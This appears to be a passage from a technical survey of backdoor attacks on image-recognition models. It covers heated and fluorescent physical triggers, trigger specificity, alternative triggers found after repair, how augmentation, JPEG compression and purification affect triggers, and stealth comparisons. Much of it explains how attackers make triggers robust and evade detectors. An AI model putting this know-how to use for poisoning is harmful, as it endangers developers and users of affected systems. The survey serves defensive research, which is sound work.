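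The trigger is a sign with a remotely controlled electric heater. In one version of the attack, a car carries the sign, and the model misses or mislabels that car only when the sign's temperature is within a chosen range. In the other, the sign stands near the road and affects every car within a certain distance, which the attacker can adjust by changing the sign's temperature. The attacker controls only the training data and can simulate the heated sign in it with uniform blocks of pixels.

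Yin and colleagues tested the attack at a traffic intersection and in a parking lot and reported an average ASR above 96%. They counted only cars that the backdoored model detected when no trigger was present, which kept ordinary detection failures out of the ASR.

*FIGhost* (2025) uses fluorescent ink on traffic signs as its trigger because someone has to remove an ordinary physical trigger by hand after the attack, and a visible laser spot can give away the attacker's position.

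Other recent work tries to make physical triggers work reliably from more viewpoints. *DETOUR* (2026) attacks object detectors with a mug as the trigger and trains on views of the mug from different sides, sizes and places. According to *CIS-BA* (2025), earlier attacks on detectors that used a T-shirt as the trigger relied on many real photographs, including extra ones taken in conditions where the trigger had worked badly. Each extra photograph adds another suspicious image to the training set.

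### What a deployed system would add

The face tests each involved five, eight or ten volunteers. Thousands of photographs of ten people show how an object works on those people in varied poses and places, but they are little evidence of how much the result would differ for others. Chen and colleagues' small test suggests the difference could be large. Wenger and colleagues' main test used the same ten people in training and testing, so it doesn't measure success on anyone else.

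The researchers also trained or downloaded the models themselves. A working face-recognition gate may find, crop and align the face, check that it belongs to a live person, and reject uncertain matches. Chen and colleagues imitated only the last step, by requiring a probability above 0.85. Pasquini and Böhme's printed triggers lowered the network's confidence, so such a threshold could block attacks that they counted as successes in their ASR. Many commercial systems also compare a new face with stored ones instead of choosing from a fixed list of names, so results for classifiers may not apply to them.

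Video can help either the attacker or the defender. If a gate opens as soon as one frame matches, an attacker whose glasses work from one angle in five only has to turn his head. The same glasses will probably fail if the gate requires several frames to match.

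## Which other inputs set off a backdoor

If an attacker poisons training images with a white 3×3 square as the trigger, the network may also respond to a grey square, a square with a missing corner, or a pattern that looks nothing like a square. Trigger specificity is the degree to which the designed trigger activates the backdoor and similar patterns do not. When specificity is low, the designed trigger is one of a wide range of inputs that activate the backdoor.

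Ordinary poisoning does little to teach the network to respond only to the exact trigger. Some training images carry that trigger and the target label, while the rest carry nothing like it and have correct labels. Most attacks don't include correctly labeled images with similar triggers, which would teach the network where the backdoor should stop working. WaNet's noise mode and the Input-Aware attack's cross-trigger mode do supply such images.

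*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme on detecting backdoors, describes two groups of unintended inputs. "Robust inputs" contain a slightly altered trigger that still works. "Side-effect inputs" contain no trigger, but the backdoored model's output for them differs from a clean model's.

### Measuring specificity

Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *BELT*, turn specificity into a score, which they call exclusivity. For each triggered image, an optimisation procedure looks for the most heavily altered trigger that still produces the target label. If δ_max is that alteration and δ_b is the largest one the permitted pixel values allow, the score is

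$$\text{Excl} = 1 - \left(\frac{\|\delta_{\max}\|}{\|\delta_b\|}\right)^{R\sqrt{N}}$$

where *N* is the number of values in the trigger and *R* is their permitted range. A score of 0% means that even the most distant alteration works, and 100% means that only the original does.

BELT is also the name of their method for raising the score. The attacker adds training images in which a random 20% of the trigger is missing and keeps their correct labels. An attacker who controls the training can also add a loss that separates the network's features for complete and incomplete triggers. These are the scores on CIFAR-10:

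| Trigger | Ordinary attack | With incomplete triggers in the data | With the extra loss as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch, 6×6 | 0% | 84.6% | 87.1% |
| Blended cartoon | 1.0% | 16.2% | 20.1% |
| ISSBA | 22.0% | 23.7% | 27.3% |
| Input-Aware | 6.2% | 29.7% | 36.7% |

The attack success rate (ASR) stayed at 97% or higher throughout. The Input-Aware attack scores low because it trains the network to reject other images' triggers but not altered versions of an image's own trigger.

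The high scores for the patch are misleading. For the ordinary patch, the search reached the greatest possible distance, 7.76. With BELT, it still reached 86% and 82% of that distance (6.68 and 6.36). The exponent, about 10 for a 6×6 colour patch, turns those modest reductions into scores above 80%. The search also treats each image separately, so some of the patterns it finds may be ordinary adversarial examples. A score for a clean model would show how many, but Qiu and colleagues don't report one.

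BELT made the backdoor harder to find by searching. Neural Cleanse no longer flagged the patch models. MOTH, a defence that retrains a model on reconstructed triggers, reduced the ordinary patch's ASR to 32.5% on CIFAR-10 but left the data-only BELT version at 98.6%. Random noise weakened the backdoor much less than missing pieces of the trigger did. Noise strong enough to cut clean accuracy from 94.9% to 69.8% left the data-only BELT version's ASR at 90.5%.

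### Searching for alternative triggers

Abad and colleagues, whose 2026 paper is about removing a trigger without removing the backdoor, argue that every practical backdoor has alternative triggers. The argument starts from their condition that a robust trigger withstands most small changes δ, such as those from compression:

$$P\big(f(T(x)+\delta) = t,\; \|\delta\| \le \varepsilon\big) \ge 1 - \eta$$

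with η close to 0. This condition implies that many near copies of the trigger also work.

Their larger claim is that patterns unlike the original work too. Let φ(*x*) be the 512 numbers that a ResNet-18 computes just before its final layer. The trigger shifts these features, on average, in the direction

$$d = \frac{\mu_{\text{trig}} - \mu_{\text{clean}}}{\|\mu_{\text{trig}} - \mu_{\text{clean}}\|}$$

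where the two μs are the average features of triggered and clean images. The final layer gives the target class a higher score when features move along *d*. Since the network reduces the thousands of values in an image to 512 features, many different pixel changes should produce a similar shift. The abstract describes this as a theoretical proof, but the paper contains no theorem. The argument makes alternative triggers plausible without establishing how small they can be or whether one fixed pattern would work on many images.

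Abad and colleagues tested whether *d* matters by moving the features of 100 clean CIFAR-10 images along it in a model backdoored with a BadNets patch. The average probability of the target label rose from about 7% to about 90% at 0.6 of the trigger's usual shift, and to nearly 100% at the full shift.

They then searched for pixel changes that have the same effect. Their feature-guided attack starts from a clean image *x* and repeatedly adjusts a copy *x′*, within a limit on the change to each pixel value, to maximise

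$$-L\big(f(x'),\, t\big) + \beta\,\varphi(x')\cdot d$$

The first term rewards the target label and the second rewards a shift along *d*. The following CIFAR-10 results are for ResNet-18 models with 10% of the training images poisoned. On the original models, the search could change each pixel value by up to 32 out of 255. BAN, like neural attention distillation (NAD), is a method for repairing a backdoored model.

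| Backdoor | Original trigger | Alternative triggers | Original, after BAN | Alternative, after BAN | Original, after NAD | Alternative, after NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 97.3% | 99.8% | 11.7% | 80.9% | 8.9% | 63.4% |
| Blended | 84.0% | 99.5% | 9.4% | 87.5% | 7.9% | 79.1% |
| WaNet | 60.3% | 100% | 8.6% | 82.0% | 10.4% | 68.1% |
| Input-Aware | 88.3% | 92.4% | 21.1% | 74.2% | 10.4% | 85.0% |

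These results for BAN and NAD support the claim that a repair can disable the original trigger while other inputs still produce the target label, but not the broader claim in the paper's introduction that success is above 90% after defences.

Abad and colleagues also tested the most direct repair, retraining the model on triggered images with their correct labels. This reduced the original trigger's ASR to about chance, except for Input-Aware triggers, but a new search often still found alternatives that worked. Retraining on the alternatives helped little. On CIFAR-10, the patterns used for this retraining still succeeded 97.7% of the time in the BadNets model, although the rate fell to 17.8% in the Input-Aware model.

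A defender who retrains a model to ignore a known trigger can't treat that trigger's low ASR as proof that the model is safe. But these experiments don't establish that the remaining weakness is the backdoor. The search uses the model's gradients to calculate a separate change for each image, as an adversarial attack does, and adversarial attacks also work on clean models. Abad and colleagues found that the original triggers succeeded only at chance level on clean models, but they didn't report how well their search for alternatives works on clean models. In the WaNet model, the alternatives succeeded 40 percentage points more often than the trigger, which suggests that they don't depend only on what the model learned from the trigger.

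The second term of the search doesn't settle this either. The features come from just before the final layer, where any change that produces the target label is likely to move them towards that class. At one point the paper defines the "backdoor region" as all features that lead to the target label, which would include the features of genuine pictures of the target class.

The misplaced patches that Neural Cleanse found in the Trojaning Attack models are better evidence of alternative triggers, because each was a fixed patch that worked on nearly all images.

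### Backdoor directions in vision transformers

Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, looked for a similar direction at every layer of a network. They used transformers with 12 processing blocks each, taken from a public benchmark. These networks have a token for each tile of the image, plus a class token. The class token gathers information from the whole image and determines the prediction.

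If *x^l* stands for the internal values at layer *l* for a clean image and *x_t^l* for the same image with the trigger, the direction is the average difference over many such pairs:

$$r^l = \text{average of } \big(x_t^l - x^l\big)$$

The researchers could then add *r* to the internal values of a clean image or subtract it from those of a triggered one. They could also remove it from the model permanently by changing the weight matrices that write to the tokens:

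$$W_{\text{new}} = W - r\,r^\top W$$

With *r* scaled to length 1, this deletes the part of each layer's output that points along *r*.

The following results are averages over 33 models in which the original trigger succeeded at least 90% of the time. Adding the direction to all tokens made the models assign the target label to 93.7% of clean images, and adding it to the class token alone did so for 67.6%. Subtracting it from all tokens restored the correct label for 53.8% of triggered images. Removing it from the weights reduced the attack success rate from 97.7% to 6.7%, while clean accuracy fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%. The main exception was the blended trigger on CIFAR-100, where the attack success rate in one model was still 53.9%.

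The repair can damage recognition of the target class more than the average accuracy shows. In a CIFAR-100 model with the Trojaning Attack patch, recall, evidently for the target class, fell from 90% to 0%, so the repaired model recognised none of that class's clean images. In a WaNet model, it fell from 75% to 14%. In such models, the direction must carry information about the target class as well as the trigger.

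The layers at which the direction worked differed between triggers:

- For patches and blended patterns, adding the direction to all tokens worked from the earliest layers. These triggers put the same pixels in the same places every time, so the average difference reproduces them well. The information reached the class token relatively late.
- For WaNet, BppAttack and Input-Aware triggers, the all-token direction was less effective in early layers, because the pixel changes vary between images.
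- For WaNet, BppAttack and ISSBA, the information reached the class token earlier than it did for fixed triggers. Karayalçin and colleagues suggest that the network can detect these slight changes in each tile separately, without first combining evidence from particular positions.

A trigger that varies from image to image can therefore still produce a shared internal signal. But calculating the direction requires the trigger, so a defender couldn't use this method on a model whose trigger they don't know.

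### A precise key or a wide region

Karayalçin and colleagues also tested whether small adversarial changes activate the backdoor when they are not aimed at the target label. They changed each pixel value in clean CIFAR-100 images by at most 8 levels to cause any misclassification, then counted how many images received the target label. The share was 0.2% for models with a blended trigger and below 1% for the Trojaning Attack patch, but between 29% and 41% for BppAttack.

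They then compared the internal effect of each adversarial change with the backdoor direction, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. At the seventh layer of a BppAttack model, the average similarity was 0.84 for images that received the target label and 0.21 for the others. In a BadNets model, both averages were 0.08 at that layer, and a clear difference appeared only near the output. The researchers attribute that difference mostly to the predicted label itself. Small adversarial changes therefore appear to use the backdoor in BppAttack models but not in BadNets ones. In BadNets models, a final-layer measurement like Abad and colleagues' could suggest a connection that measurements at earlier layers don't support.

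A patch can still have many working substitutes if the attacker or defender is allowed to change a few pixels a lot instead of all pixels a little, as in Qiu and colleagues' search.

These results are compatible with Chen and colleagues' wrong-key test, in which none of the other patterns they tried activated the backdoor. A 6×6 colour patch has 108 adjustable values, so the patches that work can vary widely in some directions and still make up a tiny fraction of all possible patches. A few arbitrary patterns will therefore probably miss them, and accidental activation can be rare, even though a defender can find a substitute trigger by optimisation.

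### Backdoor-like patterns in clean models

A search can also find a working trigger in a model that nobody poisoned. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao and colleagues define a backdoor vulnerability by three conditions, whether or not anyone planted it. The model must be accurate on ordinary images, one transformation rule must send most images of the affected classes to the target label, and a person must still recognise what each transformed image shows. In practice, they replace the human judgement with a limit on how much the trigger can change an image, and they base that limit on the published attack that the trigger imitates.

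In one normally trained ImageNet classifier, a patch covering 0.9% of the picture sent 93.8% of the 50,000 validation images to one label. Tao and colleagues also searched 20 normally trained CIFAR-10 models for triggers resembling those of known attacks. These averages use the best result from five or six target labels per model:

| Type of trigger | Average ASR in clean models |
|---|---|
| Patch | 88.3% |
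| Blended pattern | 86.4% |
| Reflection | 79.7% |
| SIG wave | 68.7% |
| Input-Aware pattern | 57.7% |
| WaNet warp | 31.5% |
| Composite of two images | 99.95% |

The composite result means little, because the trigger replaces half of the picture and a person might also label the altered picture differently. The low figure for warps suggests that a reconstructed warp with a high attack success rate would be better evidence of poisoning than a reconstructed patch.

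The most general test for a patch backdoor has the same limitation. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) states it as a question about a network *N*, a fixed patch position and a set of inputs *A*:

$$\exists\,\tau \;\; \forall x \in A: \quad N(x \text{ with patch } \tau) = t$$

The question is whether some patch τ gives every input in *A* the target label. A "yes" shows that a working patch exists, but not that anyone implanted it. For networks built from ReLU units, a standard kind that turns negative values into zero, the question is complete for the complexity class Σ₂ᵖ, meaning it is among the hardest problems in that class. Computer scientists generally believe that these problems are harder than any in NP, so an efficient method that always gives the right answer is unlikely to exist. Practical detectors search for an approximate answer instead.

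Three such detectors, Neural Cleanse, ABS and DualTanh, found 24, 53 and 65 natural backdoors in the clean models that Tao and colleagues collected. Each is a real weakness but would be a false alarm for someone looking for poisoning. A defender who only wants a safer model may not need to know where a backdoor came from. Retraining one CIFAR-10 model on generated patches reduced the ASR of natural patches from 95.0% to 26.9%, but also lowered clean accuracy from 93.1% to 91.0%.

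Proving an attack requires a comparison with other models. Tao and colleagues calculated triggers on three clean networks and tried them on others trained on the same dataset. Most of the triggers worked on more than 70% of the images, which suggests that they exploit features of the data. A suspicious pattern that also works on independently trained clean models is therefore probably natural. Poisoning is more likely if the pattern works only on the suspect model, but some natural triggers also transfer poorly. One type worked on only about half of the images when tried on three of the other networks.

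## Whether triggers survive compression, resizing and augmentation

Changes to images can defeat a trigger either during training or once the model is in use. Most developers train with data augmentation, which shows the network randomly flipped, cropped or recoloured copies of the training images. This can keep the network from learning the trigger. Once the model is in use, software may compress, resize or blur each new image, which may stop a learned trigger from working.

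### Mixing training images together

Ordinary flips and crops made Turner and colleagues' corner patch nearly useless until they put a copy in each corner. Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues (2020), in *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff*, tested two stronger methods that combine training images in pairs. Mixup averages two images and their labels with the same random weight λ:

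$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_1 + (1-\lambda)\,x_2, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_1 + (1-\lambda)\,y_2$$

CutMix pastes a random box from one image onto another and mixes their labels in proportion to area. If a box from a truck picture covers a quarter of a deer picture, the label becomes 75% "deer" and 25% "truck".

They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 after adding a 4×4 patch to correctly labelled images of one target class. The ASR is for images from one other class:

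| Augmentation | ASR, whole target class patched | Clean accuracy | ASR, 10% of class patched | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 100% | 85% | 57% | 94% |
| Mixup | 100% | 85% | 42% | 95% |
| CutMix | 36% | 94% | 23% | 95% |

Mixup fades the patch and reduces the target label's weight in the same proportion, so the patch remains good evidence for the label. CutMix can cut the patch apart, or paste it onto an image of a deer that is still labeled mostly "deer".

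The nine-point gain in clean accuracy mostly repairs damage from the poisoning. With ten equally sized classes, a good classifier scores roughly 85% if it misses nearly every clean image of one class. Borgnia and colleagues explain that CutMix makes the network learn the class's real features instead of relying on the patch. Their backdoor test used only correct labels, so it doesn't show how well CutMix works against the stronger signal from false labels.

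The size of the effect also varies between experiments. *DP-InstaHide* (2021) reports that CutMix reduced ASR from 98.3% to 14.1% in its most aggressive setting. *Erasing Self-Supervised Learning Backdoor by Cluster Activation Masking* (2023) reports that a CutMix variant also lowered ASR in self-supervised training, where the network learns from unlabelled images.

### Moving a learned patch by a few pixels

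Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, tested whether a backdoor still works when the trigger in a test image differs from the one in training. They poisoned a quarter of the CIFAR-10 training images with a 3×3 black-and-grey square in the bottom right corner. When they moved the square by two or three pixels at test time, the attack success rate (ASR) fell from 100% to below 50%. Darkening the square's grey pixels also lowered ASR sharply, but brightening them had little effect.

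A defender doesn't know where the patch is, but can transform the whole image. Li and colleagues tried a left-right flip and "ShrinkPad", which shrinks the image by a few pixels and adds a black border to restore its size. A 32×32 image shrunk to 28×28 can sit in 25 positions within the border, and ShrinkPad picks one at random. The square patch also shrinks, from 3 pixels wide to about 2.6.

The attacker can respond by transforming the poisoned images during training. For each poisoned image, the program draws a random flip and a random amount of shrinking, up to four pixels. These are the attack success rates on a ResNet-34:

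| Trigger | Training on transformed images | No processing | Flip | ShrinkPad, 2 pixels | ShrinkPad, 4 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque patch | No | 100% | 0.8% | 14.9% | 1.5% |
| | Yes | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Patch at 20% opacity | No | 100% | 0.8% | 18.2% | 1.8% |
| | Yes | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99.5% |
| Faint four-corner pattern, correct labels | No | 98.7% | 98.8% | 24.2% | 4.8% |
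| | Yes | 96.4% | 97.3% | 97.4% | 98.7% |

The four-corner pattern survives a flip because it is symmetrical. For the model with the opaque patch, flipping lowered clean accuracy from 94.1% to 93.6%, and four-pixel shrinking lowered it to 91.4%.

Li and colleagues also transformed the clean training images when they tested the improved attacks. Otherwise the black border could itself have become a trigger. The improved attacks' ASR still fell steeply once the defender shrank images by more than the four pixels used in training. Varying the trigger more requires more poisoned images, and the attack with correct labels weakened as the range of shrinking grew.

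The ordinary patch may be unusually fragile in these tests because the researchers cropped the training images before adding it, so the patch never moved during training. An attacker who controls only the training data has to add the patch to the stored images, and the victim's random crops and flips then move it. If the network still learns the patch, it will probably tolerate some movement at test time.

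*Backdoor Attack in the Physical World* (Li, Zhai and colleagues, 2021) applied the same idea to photographs of printed CIFAR-10 images. The paper shows only a few pictures. The model trained on transformed images gave the target label to all of them, while the ordinary model gave it to none.

### What each operation does to a trigger

Flipping an image moves a corner patch to the opposite corner but leaves a uniform colour shift unchanged. SIG's stripes change position but keep their width and spacing, so a convolutional network can probably still detect them. A WaNet warp becomes its mirror image, which probably won't activate the backdoor because noise mode trains the network not to respond to other warps.

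Cropping can remove a corner patch completely, but it removes only the edges of a pattern that covers the whole image. Many programs then enlarge the crop to full size, which changes the pattern's scale.

Resizing replaces pixels with weighted averages of their neighbours, so detail finer than the new grid disappears. If software halves a 32×32 image by averaging 2×2 blocks, each block of the Checkerboard trigger has two raised pixels and two lowered ones, and the changes cancel exactly. Averaging can also move BppAttack's colours off the 32 levels it rounds them to. For example, the neighbouring levels 98.7 and 106.9 average to 102.8. A uniform colour shift survives because averaging doesn't change it.

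Blurring averages neighbouring pixels without changing the image's size, so it too removes fine detail and preserves broad patterns. This is why it disabled FTrojan's trigger but not LFBA's.

Colour jitter randomly changes brightness, contrast, saturation or hue. In Li and colleagues' tests, it had almost no effect on a black-and-white patch. With the strongest hue changes, ASR stayed at 100% while clean accuracy fell to 88.5%. Random noise with a standard deviation of 20 levels also left ASR at 100% but cut clean accuracy to 36.4%, because a high-contrast square remains recognisable at noise levels that obscure the object.

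The effects on hidden strings, such as ISSBA's, are less certain. *Invisible Backdoor Triggers in Image Editing Model via Deep Watermarking* (2025) used hidden watermarks as triggers in image-editing models, which may respond differently from classifiers. Two kinds of watermark still worked after the image was JPEG-compressed or partly erased, but did poorly after rotation, blurring or cropping with resizing.

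### How JPEG rounds a trigger away

JPEG separates an image into one brightness channel and two colour channels, divides each into 8×8 blocks and applies the DCT to every block. It then divides each coefficient *X* by a step size *q* and rounds the result. Opening the file reverses the division but can't undo the rounding:

$$X' = q \cdot \text{round}\!\left(\frac{X}{q}\right)$$

Suppose a coefficient is 0 in the clean image and its quantization step is 16. If the trigger adds 6, then 6/16 = 0.375 rounds to 0 and compression removes the change. If it adds 20, then 20/16 = 1.25 rounds to 1, and the coefficient is 16 when the file is opened.

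The outcome also depends on the picture. If the coefficient was 5, adding 6 makes it 11, which rounds to 16, whereas 5 alone rounds to 0. A small change can therefore vanish in one block and grow in another. But fine-detail coefficients in photographs are mostly close to 0, so small changes to them usually vanish.

The choice of wave affects how well a trigger survives JPEG compression, which rounds each frequency coefficient to a multiple of a set step. Common software at a quality setting of 50 uses the steps in the JPEG standard's example tables. SIG's six-cycle wave at strength 20 changes three brightness coefficients in each block by roughly 50 to 75, and their steps are 10, 16 and 24, so most of the wave should survive. FTrojan's usual setting changes individual colour coefficients by less than 10 on average, and their steps are 99, which agrees with Hammoud and Ghanem's finding that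 compression disabled FTrojan.

Xue, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Compression-Resistant Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks*, measured the effect on three triggers, with JPEG and WebP at quality 50. The last column shows their own attack, described below:

| Trigger | Images | ASR, uncompressed | ASR, JPEG | ASR, JPEG2000 | ASR, WebP | ASR, resistant attack after JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
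| Gaussian noise | CIFAR-10 | 100% | 6.6% | 6.2% | 4.0% | 98.8% |
| | Faces | 100% | 11.5% | 14.6% | 12.9% | 81.8% |
| "TEST" logo | CIFAR-10 | 99.8% | 85.6% | 86.3% | 86.8% | 99.4% |
| | Faces | 99.8% | 96.1% | 95.3% | 95.1% | 99.5% |
| Trojaning Attack pattern | CIFAR-10 | 100% | 54.7% | 79.8% | 75.4% | 99.7% |
| | Faces | 99.8% | 96.6% | 96.4% | 96.3% | 99.7% |

Compression reduced the attack success rate to below 10% only for the noise trigger on CIFAR-10, although Xue and colleagues write in their abstract that it does so for common attacks. The logo trigger survived compression without any special training.

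Recent tests also show that fine detail is vulnerable. On CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues measured an ASR below 1% for their one-pixel Checkerboard at JPEG qualities from 50 to 85, however strongly they applied the grid at test time. A coarser version survived milder compression. They also deleted the highest DCT frequencies directly. Deleting a 2×2 corner of the coefficients left ASR at 95.5% when they doubled the grid's strength, but deleting a 4×4 corner or more brought it below 4%.

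Compression can also lower the model's accuracy before it stops the attack. *BadDet+* (2026) tested JPEG on backdoored object detectors and found that it reduced the attack success rate modestly but ordinary detection performance substantially. In *BackdoorIDS* (2026), a study of pretrained networks that turn images into features, one trigger appeared to fail only at quality 20, the lowest setting tested.

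### Training a backdoor to resist compression

Xue and colleagues' attacker controls the training and feeds the network both a triggered image *x_b* and a compressed copy *x_c*. For a ResNet-18, the loss on such a pair is

$$L(x_b) + L(x_c) + 0.1\,\|\phi(x_b) - \phi(x_c)\|_2$$

where φ stands for the output of the last layer. The final term penalises the network for responding differently to the two versions.

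On CIFAR-10, the attacker used 1,000 uncompressed poisoned images and 3,000 compressed copies, together 8% of the training set. Clean accuracy was 83.4%, compared with 84.4% for a clean model. With the noise trigger, the attack success rate after JPEG compression was 75.0% with only 300 compressed copies and 95.0% with 600.

The attacker doesn't need to predict the exact compression format. A network trained only on JPEG copies had an attack success rate of 67.9% after JPEG2000 compression and 72.4% after WebP. But it is unclear how much the extra loss term contributes, because Xue and colleagues don't report a model trained on compressed copies without it. Hammoud and Ghanem's attack withstood compression after training on compressed copies alone.

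### DeepSweep: retraining and filtering together

A single operation rarely stops every kind of trigger. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *DeepSweep*, searched 71 image operations for a combination that would. They used three attacks for the search and five others to check the result. Their defence has two stages:

1. Retrain the suspect model for five passes on 10,000 clean images altered by six operations: a lens-like distortion, three median filters, random shrinking with padding, and a random mix of shifting, rotating and scaling.
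2. Alter each incoming image with three of those operations, two median filters and the random mix.

A median filter replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood. A 5×5 neighbourhood centred on a 3×3 white patch contains nine white pixels and sixteen from the surrounding picture, so the filter removes the patch if the background is dark.

The table compares DeepSweep with a flip and with four-pixel ShrinkPad, neither of which retrains the model:

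| Trigger | Images | ASR, flip | ASR, ShrinkPad | ASR, DeepSweep | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after DeepSweep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White square | Traffic signs | 0.5% | 8.0% | 3.5% | 96.0% | 90.5% |
| White square, all-to-all | CIFAR-10 | 2.0% | 13.0% | 2.0% | 87.5% | 76.5% |
| Optimised square | CIFAR-10 | 9.0% | 7.5% | 4.0% | 88.0% | 78.0% |
| | Faces | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 95.5% | 87.0% |
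| Watermark | CIFAR-10 | 88.0% | 100% | 4.5% | 83.0% | 78.5% |
| | Faces | 38.5% | 99.5% | 1.0% | 96.0% | 91.0% |
| Faint optimised perturbation | CIFAR-10 | 96.5% | 73.5% | 18.0% | 90.0% | 81.0% |
| Optimised change to a few pixels | CIFAR-10 | 97.5% | 98.5% | 8.0% | 89.5% | 82.5% |

Across the eight attacks, DeepSweep reduced average ASR from 95.4% to 5.3% and average clean accuracy from 90.7% to 83.1%. Qiu and colleagues call the accuracy loss acceptable, but it raises the error rate on clean images from about 9% to 17%. Each rate is based on only 200 images.

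Flipping images reduced clean accuracy on traffic signs to 53.5%, probably because a mirrored "turn right" sign looks like "turn left". An operation that takes little compute can therefore be useless for a particular task, however well it disables the trigger.

Retraining and transforming incoming images both contribute to the defence. Applying all six operations to incoming images without retraining cut clean accuracy on faces to 40.0% and still left the watermark with an ASR of 36.0%. Retraining alone stopped the watermark on faces, but the optimised square still reached an ASR of 100% on the same dataset.

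The defence requires 10,000 clean images, which is demanding. The face dataset has only 11,070 training images, so a defender with that many clean ones could train a new model instead. Qiu and colleagues also didn't test an attacker who prepares for the defence. They argue that its randomness would make this difficult, but Li and colleagues' attacker overcame random shrinking and padding by training on randomly shrunk and padded images.

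The results for whole-image perturbations conflict. Li and colleagues used a universal adversarial perturbation as the trigger and measured an ASR of at most 3.6% after a flip and 12.4% after ShrinkPad. The faint perturbation in *DeepSweep* kept an ASR of 96.5% after a flip and 73.5% after ShrinkPad. The perturbations differ, and the spatial augmentation used in training may differ too.

### Redrawing images with a diffusion model

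A diffusion model can clean an image by adding random noise, which partly obscures the trigger, and then removing the noise step by step. Because the model has learned what ordinary pictures look like, it tends to replace unusual details with ordinary ones. *DataElixir* (2023) uses this method to purify a training set before training. The defender needs to do this only once and can then train any number of models on the purified data.

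In a later test, *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) found that DataElixir weakened its attack without stopping it. The attack targets training sets that developers enlarge with generated images:

| Dataset | ASR without purification | ASR after DataElixir |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-S | 98.3% | 78.3% |
| ImageNet-10-S | 72.4% | 51.2% |
| CelebA-S | 97.6% | 81.5% |

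The comparison doesn't report clean accuracy, so we don't know whether these reductions came with a loss of accuracy on clean images. *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses* (2025), a study of adversarial examples, gives a reason to expect such a loss. A diffusion model can make a classifier misjudge clean images that differ slightly from the training data. An accuracy test on images from the same dataset doesn't reveal these errors.

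Defenders can also purify incoming images, but this requires extra computation for each one. *Mask and Restore* (2023) tested one such method, DiffPure, on only 500 images because it was so slow. DiffPure was designed for faint adversarial changes, and it often failed to remove backdoor triggers completely.

### Trigger types and operations compared

Plain figures in this table are measured attack success rates for classifiers whose attackers did not prepare for the operation. They come from different networks and settings, so small differences mean little. The results for warps and colour shifts come from Jiang and colleagues, and those for blurring from Qiao and colleagues. Italics mark inferences from how an operation works or, for hidden strings, from the tests on image-editing models. "Not found" means a search turned up no measurement, although one may exist.

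| Trigger | Flip | Shrink and pad | 3×3 blur | Colour jitter | JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small square patch | 0.5–9.0% | 1.5–13.0% | 15.1% | 100% | 85.6–96.1% (logo) |
| Whole-image signal | 0.7–96.5% | 6.2–100% | *Smooth waves survive* | *Probably survives* | 6.6–11.5% (noise); *smooth waves survive* |
| Warp (WaNet) | *Probably fails* | 57.1% | Not found | *Probably survives* | 13.1% |
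| Uniform colour shift | *Survives* | 93.6% | *Survives* | 91.1% (jitter in training) | 96.9% |
| Fine-detail frequency trigger | Not found | *Probably fails* | 6.5% (FTrojan) | Not found | Below 1% (Checkerboard) |
| Low-frequency trigger | Not found | Not found | 98.5% (LFBA) | Not found | 92.9% (FIBA) |
| Hidden string | Not found | *Probably fails* | *Probably fails* | Not found | *Probably survives* |

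## How trigger types compare on attack success and stealth

Papers use "stealthy" for at least four properties. People may not notice the trigger. The altered image may have ordinary statistics, such as a normal frequency spectrum and the usual number of colour levels. Triggered images may mix with clean ones in the network's features instead of forming a separate group. Or the backdoor may be spread over so many weights that it can't be detected from a small set of channels.

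Tajalli and colleagues measured most of these properties together in their October 2026 study. They looked for "footprints", their word for measurable differences between clean and backdoored behaviour, in three "spaces": the image, the network's features, and its weights and channels.

### Ten attacks under one protocol

The study covers a BadNets patch, a blended pattern, WaNet, BppAttack, Narcissus, DFST's sunset style and four attacks designed to hide inside the model or to work without data. These four are Adap-Patch, Adap-Blend and Grond, which are explained below, and DFBA. In DFBA, an attacker who has a trained model but no training data rewrites one channel in each layer so that these channels carry the trigger's signal to the output.

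Tajalli and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with each attack on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny-ImageNet and Imagenette. They ran each poisoning attack at a high and a low poisoning rate, usually 5% and 0.3%, for a total of 76 backdoored models. These are the ASRs on two of the datasets:

| Attack | Attacker controls | CIFAR-10, 5% | CIFAR-10, 0.3% | Imagenette, 5% | Imagenette, 0.3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
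| BadNets patch | Data | 100% | 100% | 100% | 86.7% |
| Blended pattern | Data | 99.8% | 94.8% | 98.9% | 73.5% |
| Adap-Patch | Data | 30.1% | 92.2% | 20.2% | 0.6% |
| Adap-Blend | Data | 53.9% | 87.9% | 94.9% | 54.4% |
| Narcissus (correct labels) | Data | 100% | 98.9% | 86.1% | 13.6% |
| WaNet | Training | 98.5% | 95.3% (at 2%) | 97.2% | 61.0% |
| BppAttack | Training | 99.8% | 69.5% (at 2%) | 73.6% | 1.0% |
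| Grond (correct labels) | Training | 92.9% | 76.6% | 60.2% | 1.8% |
| DFST | Training | 100% | 100% | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| DFBA | Finished model | 100% | – | 100% | – |

At a 0.3% poisoning rate on Imagenette, the patch keeps most of its success while BppAttack, Grond and Adap-Patch fail completely. The number of poisoned images probably matters as well as the rate. Imagenette has fewer than 10,000 training images, so 0.3% is fewer than 30 poisoned images, compared with 150 on CIFAR-10.

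Attack success also depends on the network. On CIFAR-10 with 5% poisoned, the patch reached 100% ASR on a ResNet-18, a VGG-16 and a small vision transformer. BppAttack reached 99.8%, 59.5% and 3.5% respectively, and WaNet reached only 22.1% on the transformer. WaNet's ASR also varied between training runs, ranging from 63.6% to 99.8% over five runs that differed only in their random seed.

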